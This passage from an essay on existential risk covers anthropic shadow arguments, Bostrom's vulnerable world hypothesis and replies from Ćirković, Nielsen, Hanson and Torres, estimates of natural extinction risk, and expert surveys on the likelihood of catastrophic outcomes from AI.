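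The table assumes that some planets are more dangerous than others. If every planet has the same unknown danger, the table doesn't settle the matter, and the answer again depends on the disputed self-indication assumption. Thomas imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and studies Earth's history. She would treat Earth's survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything she knows about its past, and Thomas sees no reason for Jack's estimate to differ from hers.

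This is convincing if Jill would have studied Earth whatever happened to it. Whether it applies to us is less clear, since we are asking about Earth only because we survived here. Thomas accepts that his account of when people should match their beliefs to known chances is controversial. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar objection. It agreed that survivors should expect to find fewer catastrophes in their past, but questioned whether their estimates must therefore be too low.

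If Thomas is right, our species' survival so far puts an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. He discusses a 2019 calculation by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, based on the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Surviving that long is a million times as likely if the yearly risk of extinction is one in 100 million as if it is one in 14,000. But even a perfect estimate of natural risks would leave out engineered viruses and advanced AI, which nobody faced for nearly all of those 200,000 years.

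### A black ball in the urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. Bostrom accepts that their overall effect on people has been overwhelmingly positive. But a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he thinks we have avoided drawing one through luck rather than wisdom.

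Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and a few people would have used the bomb.

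Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the way the world is governed changes a great deal. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries have no reliable way to solve the most serious international problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

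The record of useful inventions is compatible with his hypothesis. Suppose one major invention in 10,000 is a black ball. The chance of drawing 1,000 inventions without finding one is about 90%, but the chance of finding at least one in the next 10,000 is about 63%.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the urn is a crude model and that luck is hard to prove. Inventors don't draw at random, because each technology builds on others. Researchers could therefore map which technologies lead to which, and spot the dangerous ones early enough to leave them alone. Ćirković compares this to a good mechanic knowing which parts of a car are likely to fail. But the map could also help someone looking for a weapon. Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so surveillance could increase the danger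 it was meant to reduce.

The physicist Michael Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which says that we are extremely unlikely ever to acquire such capabilities. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he says he took this for granted for most of his life but now has doubts. One argument for the hypothesis is that any easy way to destroy the world would already have occurred in nature. Nielsen replies that natural processes are random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a scientist who understands the problem can go straight to the dangerous ones.

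He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fires never start there naturally. But if someone made a little oxygen and a strong spark, the magnesium would burn, take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide and ignite the surrounding sand. The inhabitants could go millions of years without a fire, then lose everything soon after learning enough chemistry to start one.

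According to a summary of his 2018 post *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to cases like the easy bomb, and warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent them. Some other critics accuse Bostrom of calling for mass surveillance. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* replies that he calls it necessary only if there is a biological black ball that would let one malicious person kill billions. Bostrom says he hasn't decided whether stronger policing and global governance would be desirable overall.

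### Has technology added more dangers than it has removed?

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the growth of such dangers counts against the idea of progress. Using a list Bostrom published in 2002, Torres wrote in *Rational Capitulationism* (2009) that the number of ways civilisation could end had risen from about one to about 23 since the Second World War. Most of the worst of these involved technologies that people expected but hadn't yet built.

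The number of dangers is a poor measure of total danger, because one with a 1% chance is worse than twenty with a 0.01% chance each. A list of dangers also gets longer when more people work on it. Torres admits leaving out defensive technology, which might grow just as fast. For example, astronomers now track large asteroids, and in 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

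There is a better argument for the same conclusion. If the natural risk of extinction is at most one in 14,000 a year, it is at most about 0.7% a century, and probably far less. Even a perfect defence against asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases couldn't reduce the risk by more than that. So if nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI together add even 1% a century, technology has made extinction more likely on balance. The defences that could reverse this are mainly those against other technologies, such as vaccines that researchers can design within days of finding a new virus.

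The gains in health and wealth since 1800 still count despite the risk of catastrophe. A person can reasonably prefer a long life with a 1% chance of catastrophe to a short one with almost none. But charts of welfare leave out that risk, and a forecaster has to count it along with the gains.

### What forecasters expect from AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5%.

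In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a survey of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults. In it, 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Experts know more about the technology, but many also chose to work on it because they thought it would be useful.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel of more than 300 experts, whose median member expected AI by 2040 to matter about as much as electricity or the car. This forecast is about the size of AI's effects, and effects that large could make life either better or worse.

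Grace's survey dates from 2023 and Pew's from 2024, before companies had released most of the systems now in use, so opinions may have changed. None of the three surveys asked people how much weight they gave to humanity's long record of progress, so we can't tell whether the optimists were extrapolating from that record or had reasons specific to AI.
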